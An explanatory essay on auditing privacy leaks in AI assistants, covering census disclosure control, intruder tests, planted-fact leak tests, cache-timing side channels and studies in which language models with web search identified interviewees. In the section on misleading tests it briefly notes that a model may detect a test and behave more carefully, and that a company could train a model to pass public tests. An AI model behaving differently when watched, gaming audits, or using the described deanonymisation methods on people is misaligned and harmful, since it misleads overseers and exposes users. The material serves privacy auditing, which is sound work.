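This multiplication assumes that the facts are independent, so that opticians are as likely as anyone else to live in Leeds or learn Italian. In practice, facts about people are often related. If a quarter of the opticians in Leeds were taking the same Italian course, the expected number would be five. If two of the facts rarely occurred together, the number would be below one.

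When the expected count is one, there is only about a 37% chance that the user is the only one who fits. The intruder already knows that one user fits, and on average about one of the other 999,999 does too. If the intruder could list everyone who fits and picked one at random, the pick would be right about 63% of the time. One further independent fact, true of 10% of users, would raise the chance that the user is the only one who fits to about 90%.

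The answer also depends on the population the intruder has to search. Someone who starts from public records and doesn't know who uses the service must search the whole country. If the same percentages hold among 60 million residents, about 60 people fit the description. A husband looking at a shared account starts with one candidate, so the user isn't protected from him however many other people fit.

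For facts in fixed fields, the company is better placed than a survey office because it has records on all its users. It can count matches directly instead of multiplying percentages or using Skinner and Elliot's formula. The formula would suit a random sample of chats that a company releases, if staff first coded the chats into columns and kept one record per user. It would not suit chats that users chose to share, because some people share far more than others.

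### Free text has no list of columns

These calculations all start from a list of quasi-identifiers, and a conversation has no such list. A user who asks how to repair a kiln, mentions a sister's wedding in Porto and complains that the Sunday bus has stopped running has given three that an auditor would not have listed beforehand. Culnane and colleagues argued that even for the Australian file, which has fixed columns, nobody could predict which combinations would identify people, and they considered k-anonymity flawed for that reason.

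Wording can also reveal facts that the user never stated. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which a filter detected users describing their own age, sex, religion or similar traits, then asked a language model to infer each user's country, sex and age group from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for sex and 0.51 for age. The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and sex.

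The model also made systematic mistakes. It mistook half of the women for men and about half of the Pakistani users for people from other countries, and it put nobody aged 45 or over in the right age group. A wrong inference can lead an intruder away from the right person, but it can also lead them to attribute someone's conversations to a stranger. Country, sex and age group would rarely single anyone out by themselves, but they narrow the search when the text also mentions a kiln and a wedding in Porto.

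### Language models that put names to text

Since nobody can list the identifying facts in a conversation, researchers have measured exposure by giving the text to a language model and asking who wrote it. Several used the same 1,250 interviews, which Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. An AI had interviewed professionals, 125 of them scientists, about their use of AI.

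Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviewed scientists who mentioned published work, had a model with web search look for the publications, and checked the strongest matches by hand. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group. Lermen and colleagues had a model condense each person's text into a profile and then search the web for someone who fitted it. Because they could not confirm the scientists' identities, they also tested the method on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then counted how many users the model could still name.

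In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. They also had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew the right answers.

| Study | Text | Result | Cost or time for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists' interviews that mention publications | 6 matched to their publications | Under $0.50, about 4 minutes |
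| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists' interviews that describe past research | 9 judged right, 2 wrong | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles without direct identifiers | 226 right, 25 wrong | $1 to $4 |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 interviews | 43 consistent matches, identities unconfirmed | No cost given |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47% to 48% right for the five best set-ups | 41 to 258 seconds |

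The success rates vary mostly because they are measured on different groups of people. Li's 6 matches are a quarter of the scientists attempted but only 5% of all 125, and Wen and Li's 43 are 3.4% of everyone interviewed. The high rates come from people who had already put their names and careers online, so they are weak evidence about an average user of an assistant. Rates also vary by occupation. Averaged over all set-ups, Wen and Li's models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, perhaps because a professor's post and publications identify one person, while many actors share the same credits.

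For an auditor, the more worrying figure is the share of named matches that are right, the free-text counterpart of θ. It was about 4% in the 2% samples of the British census and 90% for the Hacker News profiles. Wen and Li found that, for the six strongest set-ups, between 89% and 97% of the answers a model rated as highly confident were right. An intruder who will take any victim can therefore run a whole file through a model and look only at the confident answers. At Li's price, trying all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625.

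Masking names and places, the usual protection, did little to stop this. Wen and Li masked 143 synthetic interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still named the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%. Even then, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and named the right person. Blocking web search doesn't fully prevent identification either, because three models whose weights anyone can download named between 15% and 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training.

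Li told Anthropic about the matches the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the interviews and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. The AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so some may not have understood how easily a reader could identify them.

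None of these researchers tried to identify people from an assistant's saved memories. Saved memories might be easier to use than interviews, because they are already short profiles of stated and inferred facts, which Lermen and colleagues first had to build from scattered posts. An auditor could test this with volunteers who agree to let a model search for them, comparing the results from their memories and their full chats.

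## Running a leak test with planted facts and hired intruders

Counts of how many people share a combination of facts predict what an intruder could do. In an intruder test, a statistical office has people attack its data before release and records how often they succeed. The UK Office for National Statistics (ONS) ran one such test on its 2011 census tables and another on its 2021 outputs. An auditor can test an assistant the same way by putting planted facts in test accounts. These are random, invented pieces of information, so if one later appears elsewhere, it proves a leak.

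### The 2011 census test

ONS wanted practical evidence partly because the Department of Health had lost a court case without it. The department had refused to publish abortion counts below ten. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer (2013), in *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census*, explain that the High Court ruled against the department in 2011, largely because it could not show that anyone might be identified from the figures.

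The 2011 census tables contained many counts of one, for areas with as few as 40 households. To protect the people behind these counts, ONS swapped some households' records with those of similar households elsewhere, so a count of one might be a real resident or someone whose record came from another area. Its policy required "sufficient uncertainty" about such counts. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean, at a minimum, that most claims to have found someone should be wrong.

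Only people with security clearance could see the unpublished tables, so ONS could not hire outsiders freely. It recruited 18 intruders, ranging from administrative officers to directors. One was an external contractor, and only two knew much about disclosure control. Each received draft tables for an area of their choice, from a set of 89, with maps and a guide to finding people online. They worked for about three and a half hours on two laptops, one holding the tables and the other connected to the internet. ONS offered to refund up to £50 spent on people-search websites.

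For each claim, the intruder wrote down a name, an address, the table cell and how confident they were. Staff then traced the cell to the original census form and checked whether the name and address matched.

The 18 intruders made more than 50 claims, and none made more than eight. Tudor and colleagues give no overall success rate, but their breakdowns imply that about 45% of the claims were right. Intruders were right more often about themselves and their families (61%) than about neighbours (36%). Some who thought they had found themselves were wrong, sometimes because they had forgotten what their household wrote on the form. Only one claim came from matching online information to the tables, and it was wrong.

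| Intruder's confidence in the claim | Claims that were right |
|---|---|
| 80% or higher | 47% |
| 60% to 79% | 67% |
| 40% to 59% | 38% |
| 20% to 39% | 11% |
| Below 20% | None |

ONS considered this a good result, since even the most confident claims were wrong more often than right. But with about 50 independent claims, a 45% success rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, so the true rate could be above half. Claims by the same intruder are not independent, which widens the margin further.

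Intruders relied on a small number of tables, nearly all of which included both age and sex. ONS used the test results to prioritise the tables that seemed to need attention in its review before publication. The final changes to the tables were very minor.

### The 2021 test

For the 2021 census, ONS added an online tool that lets people build their own tables. ONS continued to use record swapping and also made small random changes to counts. It says these changes affect about 14% of the cells in a typical table.

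ONS recruited 51 staff for the new intruder test, and 30 took part, fitting it around their normal work over three weeks. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports that they made 81 claims, of which 40 (49%) were right. A claim typically took 5 to 30 minutes, and 59 of the 81 were about family or friends.

UK Data Service's *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023) summarises the outcome differently, stating that most intruders were unsuccessful. Both accounts could be true if a minority of intruders made most of the correct claims. The slides add that the test confirmed a risk from detailed classifications in small areas.

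ONS did leave very detailed classifications out of the table-building tool, but it is unclear how much the test influenced this. The UK Statistics Authority's *Census outputs and Statistical Disclosure Control* (2023) gives a different reason: a classification with several hundred categories would produce such low counts that the tool would refuse most requests.

Both tests suggest that an auditor should worry most about intruders who already know the target. But what intruders know at the start can matter just as much when the target is a stranger. In another test, on a survey that *A Critical Appraisal* calls the LCF, intruders who had only addresses made one correct one-to-one match. When they also used a code for the respondent's small area, they made 18 correct matches, 14 of them one-to-one. An auditor who tests only one level of prior knowledge could easily miss such a jump.

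Intruder tests take a lot of work, mainly because someone has to collect information about real people. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) cites a test in which gathering information on 100 people took about three person-months, and recommends the method only for new kinds of data whose risk is hard to calculate. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* suggests considering an intruder test when an office links survey answers to administrative records. An assistant's memory also seems new enough to justify the work, and using planted facts reduces that work because the auditor invents the people.

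### A procedure for an assistant

Suppose an auditor wants to test Hobart, the imaginary assistant from the example inventory. The auditor opens several thousand accounts and gives each one an ordinary history of chats about recipes, work and holidays. The auditor plants facts in some of these histories and leaves the other accounts without them as controls.

It is better to build each planted fact from ordinary parts chosen at random than to use a random code such as "QX71-TEAL", which would be easy to spot if it leaked but is unlike what users normally say. If the auditor picks a sister's name from 1,000, her trade from 500 and her town from 2,000, there are a billion possible combinations, so a full match in a stranger's account is almost certainly a leak. A match on the trade alone might be a coincidence, so the auditor needs a guessing baseline to interpret it.

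The auditor should plant the facts by chatting with Hobart rather than writing them directly into its memory, because the test should cover what Hobart saves. The auditor should then check that Hobart can recall each fact where it should. If Hobart never stored the sister's trade, the trade's absence from other settings isn't evidence that Hobart keeps settings apart.

Before any probing, the auditor writes down where each planted fact may appear. For example, the assistant may use the sister's trade in advice about her birthday present, but not in a message to someone buying a keyboard. If the auditor decided this afterwards, it would be too easy to excuse a leak.

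The auditor then probes for the planted fact from the same account in other settings, such as the kitchen speaker, the agent's messages and the titles of shared pages. Some probes are everyday requests, and others are deliberate attempts to extract the fact. The auditor also probes from other accounts, including those of strangers, those in the same company workspace and those in use at the same moment. After deleting the fact, the auditor repeats some of the probes to check whether deletion works.

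Software can search the answers for exact matches, but a person or a language model has to look for paraphrases. These scorers should not be told which accounts contained which facts. The auditor should also give them some reserve facts, created in the same way as the planted ones but never entered into any account. If the scorers report matches for reserve facts about as often as for planted ones, the matches are coincidences.

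The control accounts help detect leaks that consist only of hints. Suppose 200 test users have told Hobart they are pregnant and 200 control users have not, and someone asks each account's kitchen speaker for a cheese board. If the speaker leaves out soft cheese for 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, it is revealing pregnancies without mentioning them.

Hired intruders can try attacks that the plan left out. Because the people in the accounts are invented, the auditor can recruit outsiders, which ONS could not easily do. Each intruder plays a role from the inventory and starts with what that person would know. For instance, the "partner" gets a page about the account's owner, and the "buyer" gets only the sales listing. As in the ONS tests, the intruders record each claim, how confident they are in it and how long it took.

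### PersistBench as a test of same-user leaks

Pulipaka and colleagues built a simpler version of the same-account test. Each of its 200 cases pairs a question with 4 to 16 invented memories, some about an unrelated part of the user's life. A second model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of memory, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

To find difficult cases, a program generated many variations and kept those that made three models misuse the memories. The researchers tried the best of these on three other models, and human reviewers checked every remaining case.

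The median failure rate was 53%, but rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 failed in 4% of cases, GPT-4o in 13%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 18%, Gemini 3 Pro in 59.5% and a reasoning version of Qwen3 in 91%. The companies have released newer models since, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. But because models given identical memories can fail at such different rates, an auditor needs to repeat the test whenever a company changes the model.

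A low leakage rate can also mean that a model rarely uses memory. GPT-4o failed to use memories properly in 53% of the cases where they would have helped, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers saw the same trade-off when they showed the model only memories worded similarly enough to the question. At the strictest setting, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

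Two features of the design raise the headline rates. First, each model answered every question three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. A model that failed 53% of cases could have given bad answers only 22% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is about 0.53. That share would be higher if the same cases tended to fail every time.

The second is the deliberate search for difficult cases. When the researchers shuffled the memories randomly among the cases, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12. A model that failed 53% of the original cases would fail about 4% to 27% of the shuffled ones. That range is probably a better guide to ordinary use, although the questions and memories are still invented.

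PersistBench also leaves out much of what an auditor needs to test. It supplies the memories ready-made, so it cannot show whether a product saves something it shouldn't. It scores how far irrelevant memories distort an answer, whereas another benchmark, CIMemories, checks whether a model discloses or withholds particular facts. PersistBench also has no agents that write to other people, and it cannot detect leaks between users because each case involves only one user.

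### Detecting sharing between users from response times

A system can reveal something about one user to another without showing any of the first user's conversation. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this in the services developers use to send prompts to models. To save computation, some of these services store their calculations for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text, so the second prompt gets a faster reply. If users share this store, or cache, a fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

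The researchers used two accounts, which they called the victim and the attacker. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker's account then sent one that shared the first 95% of them. For comparison, they also timed completely new random prompts, which could not benefit from the cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order, and calculated

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_shared(t) − F_new(t)

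where F(t) is the share of replies that began within time t. If 90% of the replies to shared openings began within 0.2 seconds, but only 10% of the replies to new prompts did, D would be at least 0.8. A standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the service had no cache. The researchers reported caching only when this probability was below 1 in 100 million, with an even stricter threshold where they ran several versions of a test. Even 100 such tests would have less than a one in a million chance of producing a single false alarm.

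In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers. At seven of the eight, unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, though only for a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For the chat models they tested from OpenAI and Anthropic, they found sharing only within a customer's own organisation. This matched the companies' documentation, which is good evidence that the test works. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

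An attacker could use the leak to check whether someone had recently sent a prompt with a particular long opening, but the researchers could not work out an unknown prompt word by word. With short prompts, using the timings to detect caching worked no better than chance. The audit did not cover consumer chat products, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude users could learn about each other in this way.

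The most instructive result for an auditor is that the timing test missed DeepSeek's cache. DeepSeek reported its cache use in each reply, but the response times showed no detectable difference. The reported figures confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If users had shared a cache, the timing test would not have detected it. A strict significance test protects a company from false accusations, but a non-significant result does not rule out a leak.

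### How much a clean result shows

Suppose Hobart's auditor sends 100,000 probes from other accounts and finds no planted facts. If the true leak rate is p and the probes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100,000) ≈ 3 / 100,000

If 100,000 probes produce no leaks, the auditor can put an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the leak rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one leak more than 95% of the time. In general, the limit after n clean probes is about 3/n. A rate of 3 in 100,000 would still mean 30,000 leaks in a billion conversations. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the auditor would need about three billion clean probes. For very rare leaks, examining how the system separates users' data makes more sense than sending more probes.

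A survey statistician would also object that the probes are not independent. Probes from one account share its settings, its region and often its server, so they tend to leak or stay clean together. Survey offices face the same problem when they interview several people in each household or street. They allow for it with the formula

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of probes per account and ρ is the correlation between probes from the same account. With 1,000 accounts, 100 probes from each and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 100,000 probes are then worth only about 16,800 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 1.8 in 10,000.

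The auditor can recover most of this loss by spreading the same number of probes over more accounts.

| Accounts | Probes from each | Effective sample | 95% upper limit | Leaks this would allow in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | about 2,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 16,800 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 180,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | about 69,000 | 4.3 in 100,000 | 43,000 |
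| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |

More probes from the same accounts help much less. If results within an account have a correlation of 0.05, even an unlimited number of probes from that account gives only as much information as 20 independent ones.

The auditor can't estimate the correlation from a test that finds no leaks, but could borrow a value from an earlier test that did find some, or report the limit for several values. In the worst case, every probe from an account gives the same result, so 1,000 accounts count as only 1,000 probes and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

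The limit must also allow for leaks the scorers miss. If the auditor inserts known leaks into the answers and the scorers catch 80% of them, the limit rises from 1.8 to about 2.2 in 10,000.

Measuring same-user leaks takes far fewer probes if they are anywhere near as common as in PersistBench. With 200 cases, Pulipaka and colleagues could estimate most models' failure rates to within about seven percentage points.

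### Ways a leak test can mislead

All these limits describe the conversations in the test, and real conversations may leak more because planted facts can differ from what users say. An assistant might ignore a single remark about a sister's trade but save a divorce that comes up in forty chats. The type of fact also matters, since Claude does not store health information by default. A test that planted only illnesses might find no leaks even if addresses and salaries leaked. New test accounts also have short histories, whereas an assistant may have condensed a real user's chats many times. The auditor should plant several types of fact, mention some of them repeatedly and let some accounts age for months.

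A language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. An account with little history whose user mentions one secret and then tries to extract it looks like a privacy test. The auditor can disguise the probes by placing them among everyday errands, with the typing errors and changes of subject found in real chats. The auditor can also openly label some probes as tests. If the model leaks much less on those, its behaviour depends on whether it detects a test, and the unlabelled probes may also underestimate leakage. This does not affect leaks that bypass the model, such as those from a shared cache or a record filed under the wrong user.

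Those leaks pose a different problem, because the fault may appear only when the system is busy. A few quiet test accounts would probably never have triggered the ChatGPT bug of March 2023, which required a request to be cancelled at exactly the wrong moment. Suppose a fault leaks data in 1 in 1,000 conversations, but only during one overloaded hour a month. If the auditor spreads 100,000 probes evenly over the month, about 139 fall in that hour, and the chance of seeing at least one leak is only 13%. It would be better to send many of the probes at peak times, and to overload a separate copy of the service while cancelling and delaying requests.

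Finally, the testers may be less capable than a real intruder. Tudor and colleagues concluded that identifying anyone in the 2011 tables without personal knowledge was virtually impossible, but their intruders had one afternoon and searched for people one at a time. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment on Hacker News users, a language model did this kind of work for a few dollars per person. Hired intruders should therefore have the best available models to search for background information and to write and revise their probes. The auditor should also keep some test cases secret, because a company can train its model to pass any that are public.

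## Telling a real leak from a correct guess

When an intruder makes a correct claim about someone, the release may have revealed the fact, or the intruder may have guessed it. A success rate therefore means little until an auditor knows how often guessing alone would succeed. The US Census Bureau attacked its own 2010 census, reported very large numbers of successes, and then argued publicly for years with outside researchers about how many of them were lucky guesses.

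### Rebuilding person records from tables

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. Most tables went down to the census block, the Bureau's smallest area, which can have one resident or more than 1,000. The tables had no minimum population, although the Bureau's microdata files could not identify any area with fewer than 100,000 people. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested whether such detailed tables were safe. They used 34 of the table sets to rebuild a record for each person in the country, giving block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

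The method treats the tables as a set of equations. For each block, let x(s, a, r) be the number of residents with sex s, age a, and combination r of race and ethnicity. These numbers are unknown, but they must be whole and can't be negative, and every published count is a sum of some of them. For women aged 25 to 29, for example,

Σ_r x(female, 25–29, r) = the published number of women aged 25 to 29

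where the sum runs over all 126 combinations of race and ethnicity. Software then searches for whole numbers that satisfy all the equations at once. Any solution amounts to a list of the block's residents without their names.

In a hypothetical block with four residents, one table shows a man and two women, all aged 40 to 44, and a woman aged 25 to 29. A second shows that one of the women is Asian and everyone else is White. Two lists of residents fit these tables, because the Asian woman could belong to either age band. If a third table shows one Asian resident under 30, only one list fits. Together, the tables reveal each resident's sex, age band and race, although no single table combines all three.

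An intruder who finds one solution needs to know whether others exist, since the software might have picked the wrong one. Abowd and colleagues calculated what they call solution variability, an upper limit on how much any two solutions for a block can differ. If it is zero, only one list of residents fits the tables. In the imaginary block, it is above zero with two tables and zero with three. The calculation uses only published figures, so an intruder can tell which blocks they have rebuilt exactly.

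Solution variability was zero in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, meaning that only one set of records fit the published tables for each of those blocks. These records give ages in bands (single years up to 21, then ranges of two to five years). They also match the Bureau's file after record swapping, which differs from what people wrote on their forms. When Abowd and colleagues compared the rebuilt records for the whole country with the original answers, 91.9% agreed when ages were compared in bands, but only 46.6% agreed on exact age. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau was more likely to swap households, agreement using age bands fell to 74%.

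### Comparing the attack with two guessers

The rebuilt records have no names, so the researchers gave their hypothetical intruder a list of names with addresses, sexes and ages. The intruder links each name to a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and reads off the person's race and ethnicity. One version of the list combined files that the Bureau had bought from four commercial firms around 2010. Its quality was poor, with only 37% of its usable entries agreeing with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The other version came from the census itself and represented an intruder with excellent information.

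For comparison, Abowd and colleagues devised two guessing methods that use only the racial and ethnic make-up of each block. The first always guesses the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The second guesses each combination as often as it occurs in the block, so in a block that is 70% non-Hispanic White, it guesses non-Hispanic White 70% of the time.

| How the intruder infers race and ethnicity | Correct for everyone, commercial list | Correct for everyone, census-quality list | Correct for people who stand out, census-quality list |
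|---|---|---|---|
| From the rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Always guessing the most common combination | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Over the whole population, the attack was hardly better than guessing, and with the commercial list it was worse than always naming the most common combination. The results differ in the last column, which covers 3.4 million people in blocks with zero solution variability. Each is the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and their race or ethnicity differs from the most common one there.

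The attack exposed about 68% of those 3.4 million people, not 95%. The intruder could link only 2.4 million of them to a rebuilt record, and the inferred race and ethnicity were right for 2.3 million. Most of the others probably escaped exposure because the Bureau had swapped their households into another block.

An example from Abowd and colleagues helps show how an attack can look useless on average and still expose people. A block has 20 male residents, of whom 12 are non-Hispanic White, five are non-Hispanic Black, one is non-Hispanic Asian, one is Hispanic Black and one is Hispanic White. All are 20 years old except the Hispanic White man, who is 21. Someone who guesses "non-Hispanic White" every time is right about 12 of them. An intruder with the rebuilt records can't tell the 20-year-olds apart and has to match them to names at random, which gets nine right on average. The intruder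 also gets the 21-year-old right because no one else is his age, which brings the average to ten. The guesser is right about two more people, but only the intruder learns the 21-year-old's ethnicity with certainty.

The comparison is based on a thought experiment in which one person's form is missing. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can infer that a particular resident is probably White, and could do so just as confidently if she had never filled in her form, so the inference does not expose her answers. But if the 21-year-old had not filled in his form, the intruder would have had no record to link to him. Abowd and colleagues count an inference as a breach of confidentiality when it depends on the person's own answers. Removing each American in turn and repeating the attack would take far too much computing, so they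 used the two guessers instead.

### What the critics got right

The guessers came late. When the Bureau first described the attack, it reported that 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, and gave no figure for guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, supplied one. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes, filled them with people of random age and sex, and then looked for 10,000 more random combinations of age and sex in each block. They found a match 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone in a real block its most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time, so the share expected to match on everything was

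0.526 × 0.778 = 0.409

or 40.9%. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that the attack did little better than a random number generator and posed no credible threat.

They were right that the Bureau needed a baseline, and Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the national figures published later support this. In a 2021 court case, the Bureau's chief scientist said the attack exposed at least 52 million people and perhaps as many as 179 million. Such totals mean little without a baseline. In the later version with the census-quality list, the attack was right about 208.5 million people, but always guessing the most common combination was right about 205.1 million.

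But 40.9% overstates how often guessing succeeds. Ruggles and Van Riper counted a match whenever anyone in the block fitted a random combination, so three random 30-year-old women could all match the same real one. Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only once. The 40.9% also comes mostly from large blocks, where almost any combination of age and sex occurs by chance. In a block of about 250 people, the size the average person lives in, a random combination matches someone 75.8% of the time. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the figure is 2.6%, even without requiring a match on race or ethnicity. The Bureau's early attack matched just over 20% of records in those blocks on all the characteristics, so a real leak is easiest to distinguish from luck in small blocks.

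Ruggles and Van Riper explain that the match rate was only 20% because the main table gives ages in five-year bands, and someone who picks a year at random from a band will be right about a fifth of the time. They add that an intruder can turn the same table into a nearly perfect list of residents with ages in bands. That seems to concede the Bureau's main point, because someone who wants to know the race of the only woman aged 35 to 39 on a block doesn't need her exact age.

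They also cited an experiment in which the Bureau swapped half of all households and the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. They argued that the matches must be mostly chance if swapping so many households makes so little difference. This is a good argument against using the overall match rate. But in a later test on the people who stand out, swapping half of all households cut the accuracy of the intruder's claims from 95% to 78%, and the noise the Bureau adopted for the 2020 census cut it to 22%, which is close to guessing.

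Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that many different sets of records fit the same tables. One area of Laramie County, Wyoming, had 13 non-Hispanic Black men aged 25 to 29, spread over nine blocks. The tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29, but not who lived where. The number of ways to assign the ages is

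13! / (1! × 7! × 2! × 2! × 1!) = 308,880

Muralidhar produced ten versions of the records for all 338 men in that age band and linked each version to an invented list of names. On average, only 16% of the records got the same name in any two versions, and none got the same name in all ten.

This is a good reason to distrust the attack's exact ages, but the number of Black men aged 25 to 29 in any given block is the same in all 308,880 assignments, and Abowd and colleagues claim certainty only about age bands. In 26 of the blocks, only one man was in this age band. Across the ten versions, each of these men's records received either his own name or no name. An intruder with the same list who matched on the age band instead of the exact age would have named all 26 correctly.

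Other objections still hold. The 95% figure is for an intruder who has census-quality information. With the commercial list, the attack was also about 95% accurate for people who stand out, but only among entries that listed the person in the right block, and an intruder could not tell which entries those were. Even among those entries, it was right about only 560,000 people. The researchers also used the confidential answers to decide who stood out. A real intruder would have to decide from the rebuilt records, and swapping had put some of those in the wrong block.

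The critics also doubt that anyone would bother to attack census data. Ruggles and Van Riper point out that the census asks only for basic facts, many of them available from voter registers or property records. Abowd and colleagues answer that commercial files often lack such facts about children, and that other 2010 tables could expose same-sex couples or tenants housing more people than their lease allows. That is plausible, but their attack recovered only race and ethnicity. On balance, the Bureau did break its promise to a minority of respondents, though to far fewer than its early totals suggested.

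### Reporting success above guessing

An auditor of a chat assistant should report how far an intruder's success rate exceeds a guesser's, and should give separate figures for the people a guesser would get wrong. Suppose Hobart's auditor has 1,000 test accounts, 50 of which belong to people on a medical diet. A visitor who assumes that nobody is on one will be right 95% of the time. If Hobart's kitchen speaker reveals 30 of the 50 diets, and the visitor keeps the same assumption about everyone else, the success rate rises to 98%. The overall rate has risen by only three percentage points, but the rate for people on a medical diet has risen from zero to 60%.

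Only 50 of the 1,000 accounts belong to owners on a medical diet, so the 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The Bureau couldn't choose its population, but Hobart's auditor invents the test users and can reduce that margin by putting half of them on a medical diet. The auditor also needs to count wrong claims, because a visitor who claimed that every owner was on a medical diet would be right about all 50 and wrong about the other 950.

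The guesser should know everything the intruder knows. The Bureau's guessers knew less, because the hypothetical intruder had people's names, and a surname often suggests ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues reply that the attack didn't use names either, and they treat the measured gap as a lower limit on the true one. That seems doubtful for people who stand out, because surnames could help a guesser who is right 20% of the time much more than an attack that is already right 95% of the time.

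For an assistant, a suitable guesser is a capable language model that is given what the intruder already knows but has no access to the account. If a landlord knows an applicant's name, age and job, the model should guess the applicant's income from those three facts. The landlord's own estimate is evidence of a leak by the applicant's agent only if it is more accurate than the model's guess.

With saved memories, an auditor can also run the comparison that was impractical for the census. They delete one memory, ask the same questions many times, and see whether the answers change. If Hobart recommends alcohol-free bars just as often without the note that its user has stopped drinking, the note isn't the cause. For a training leak, the same comparison would mean retraining the model without that user's chats, so a sound baseline is much harder to get.

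### Strangers' bank balances or invented ones

Language models sometimes invent facts, a complication that census tables don't have. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes more than two dozen internal posts that Reuters reviewed, in which Meta employees discussed the company's Muse agent. One employee regularly received fishing weather and tides from Muse, and in early November 2026 a message also listed balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and products they hadn't ordered.

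Meta said that many of these messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and that it had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real. A screenshot can't show whether a balance was leaked or invented, because both look the same.

Only Meta can search its records for a user with those balances, which would probably settle whether Muse leaked them. Suppose a million Muse users have accounts at both banks, and balances are spread evenly over the million possible amounts below $10,000. At least one user would probably match the Capital One figure by coincidence. The chance that any user matched both figures by coincidence would be about one in a million, so a double match would be very strong evidence of a leak. If nobody matched and the records were complete, Muse almost certainly made the figures up.

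Another complaint about Muse was easier to check. An employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, to reproduce this. On an Android phone, Muse read the text of Signal messages from the phone's notifications, using a permission granted during setup. The testers knew what the messages said, so they could tell that Muse was not inventing the text.

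A planted fact gives an auditor the same advantage for leaks between users. Suppose the auditor gives each of 1,000 test users a dog, with a name drawn at random from a list of 1,000. The auditor then uses unrelated accounts to ask Hobart once for the name of each user's dog. If Hobart has no access to the answers, each reply has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the auditor should expect about one correct reply.

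Twelve hits would be clear evidence of a leak, because the chance of getting 12 or more by luck is less than one in a billion. Subtracting the one hit expected by luck suggests that Hobart leaked the name in about 1.1% of attempts. Three hits would prove little, since luck alone produces at least that many about 8% of the time. The auditor should then repeat the test with new names rather than keep running it until it appears to show a leak, which would make a lucky result much more likely.

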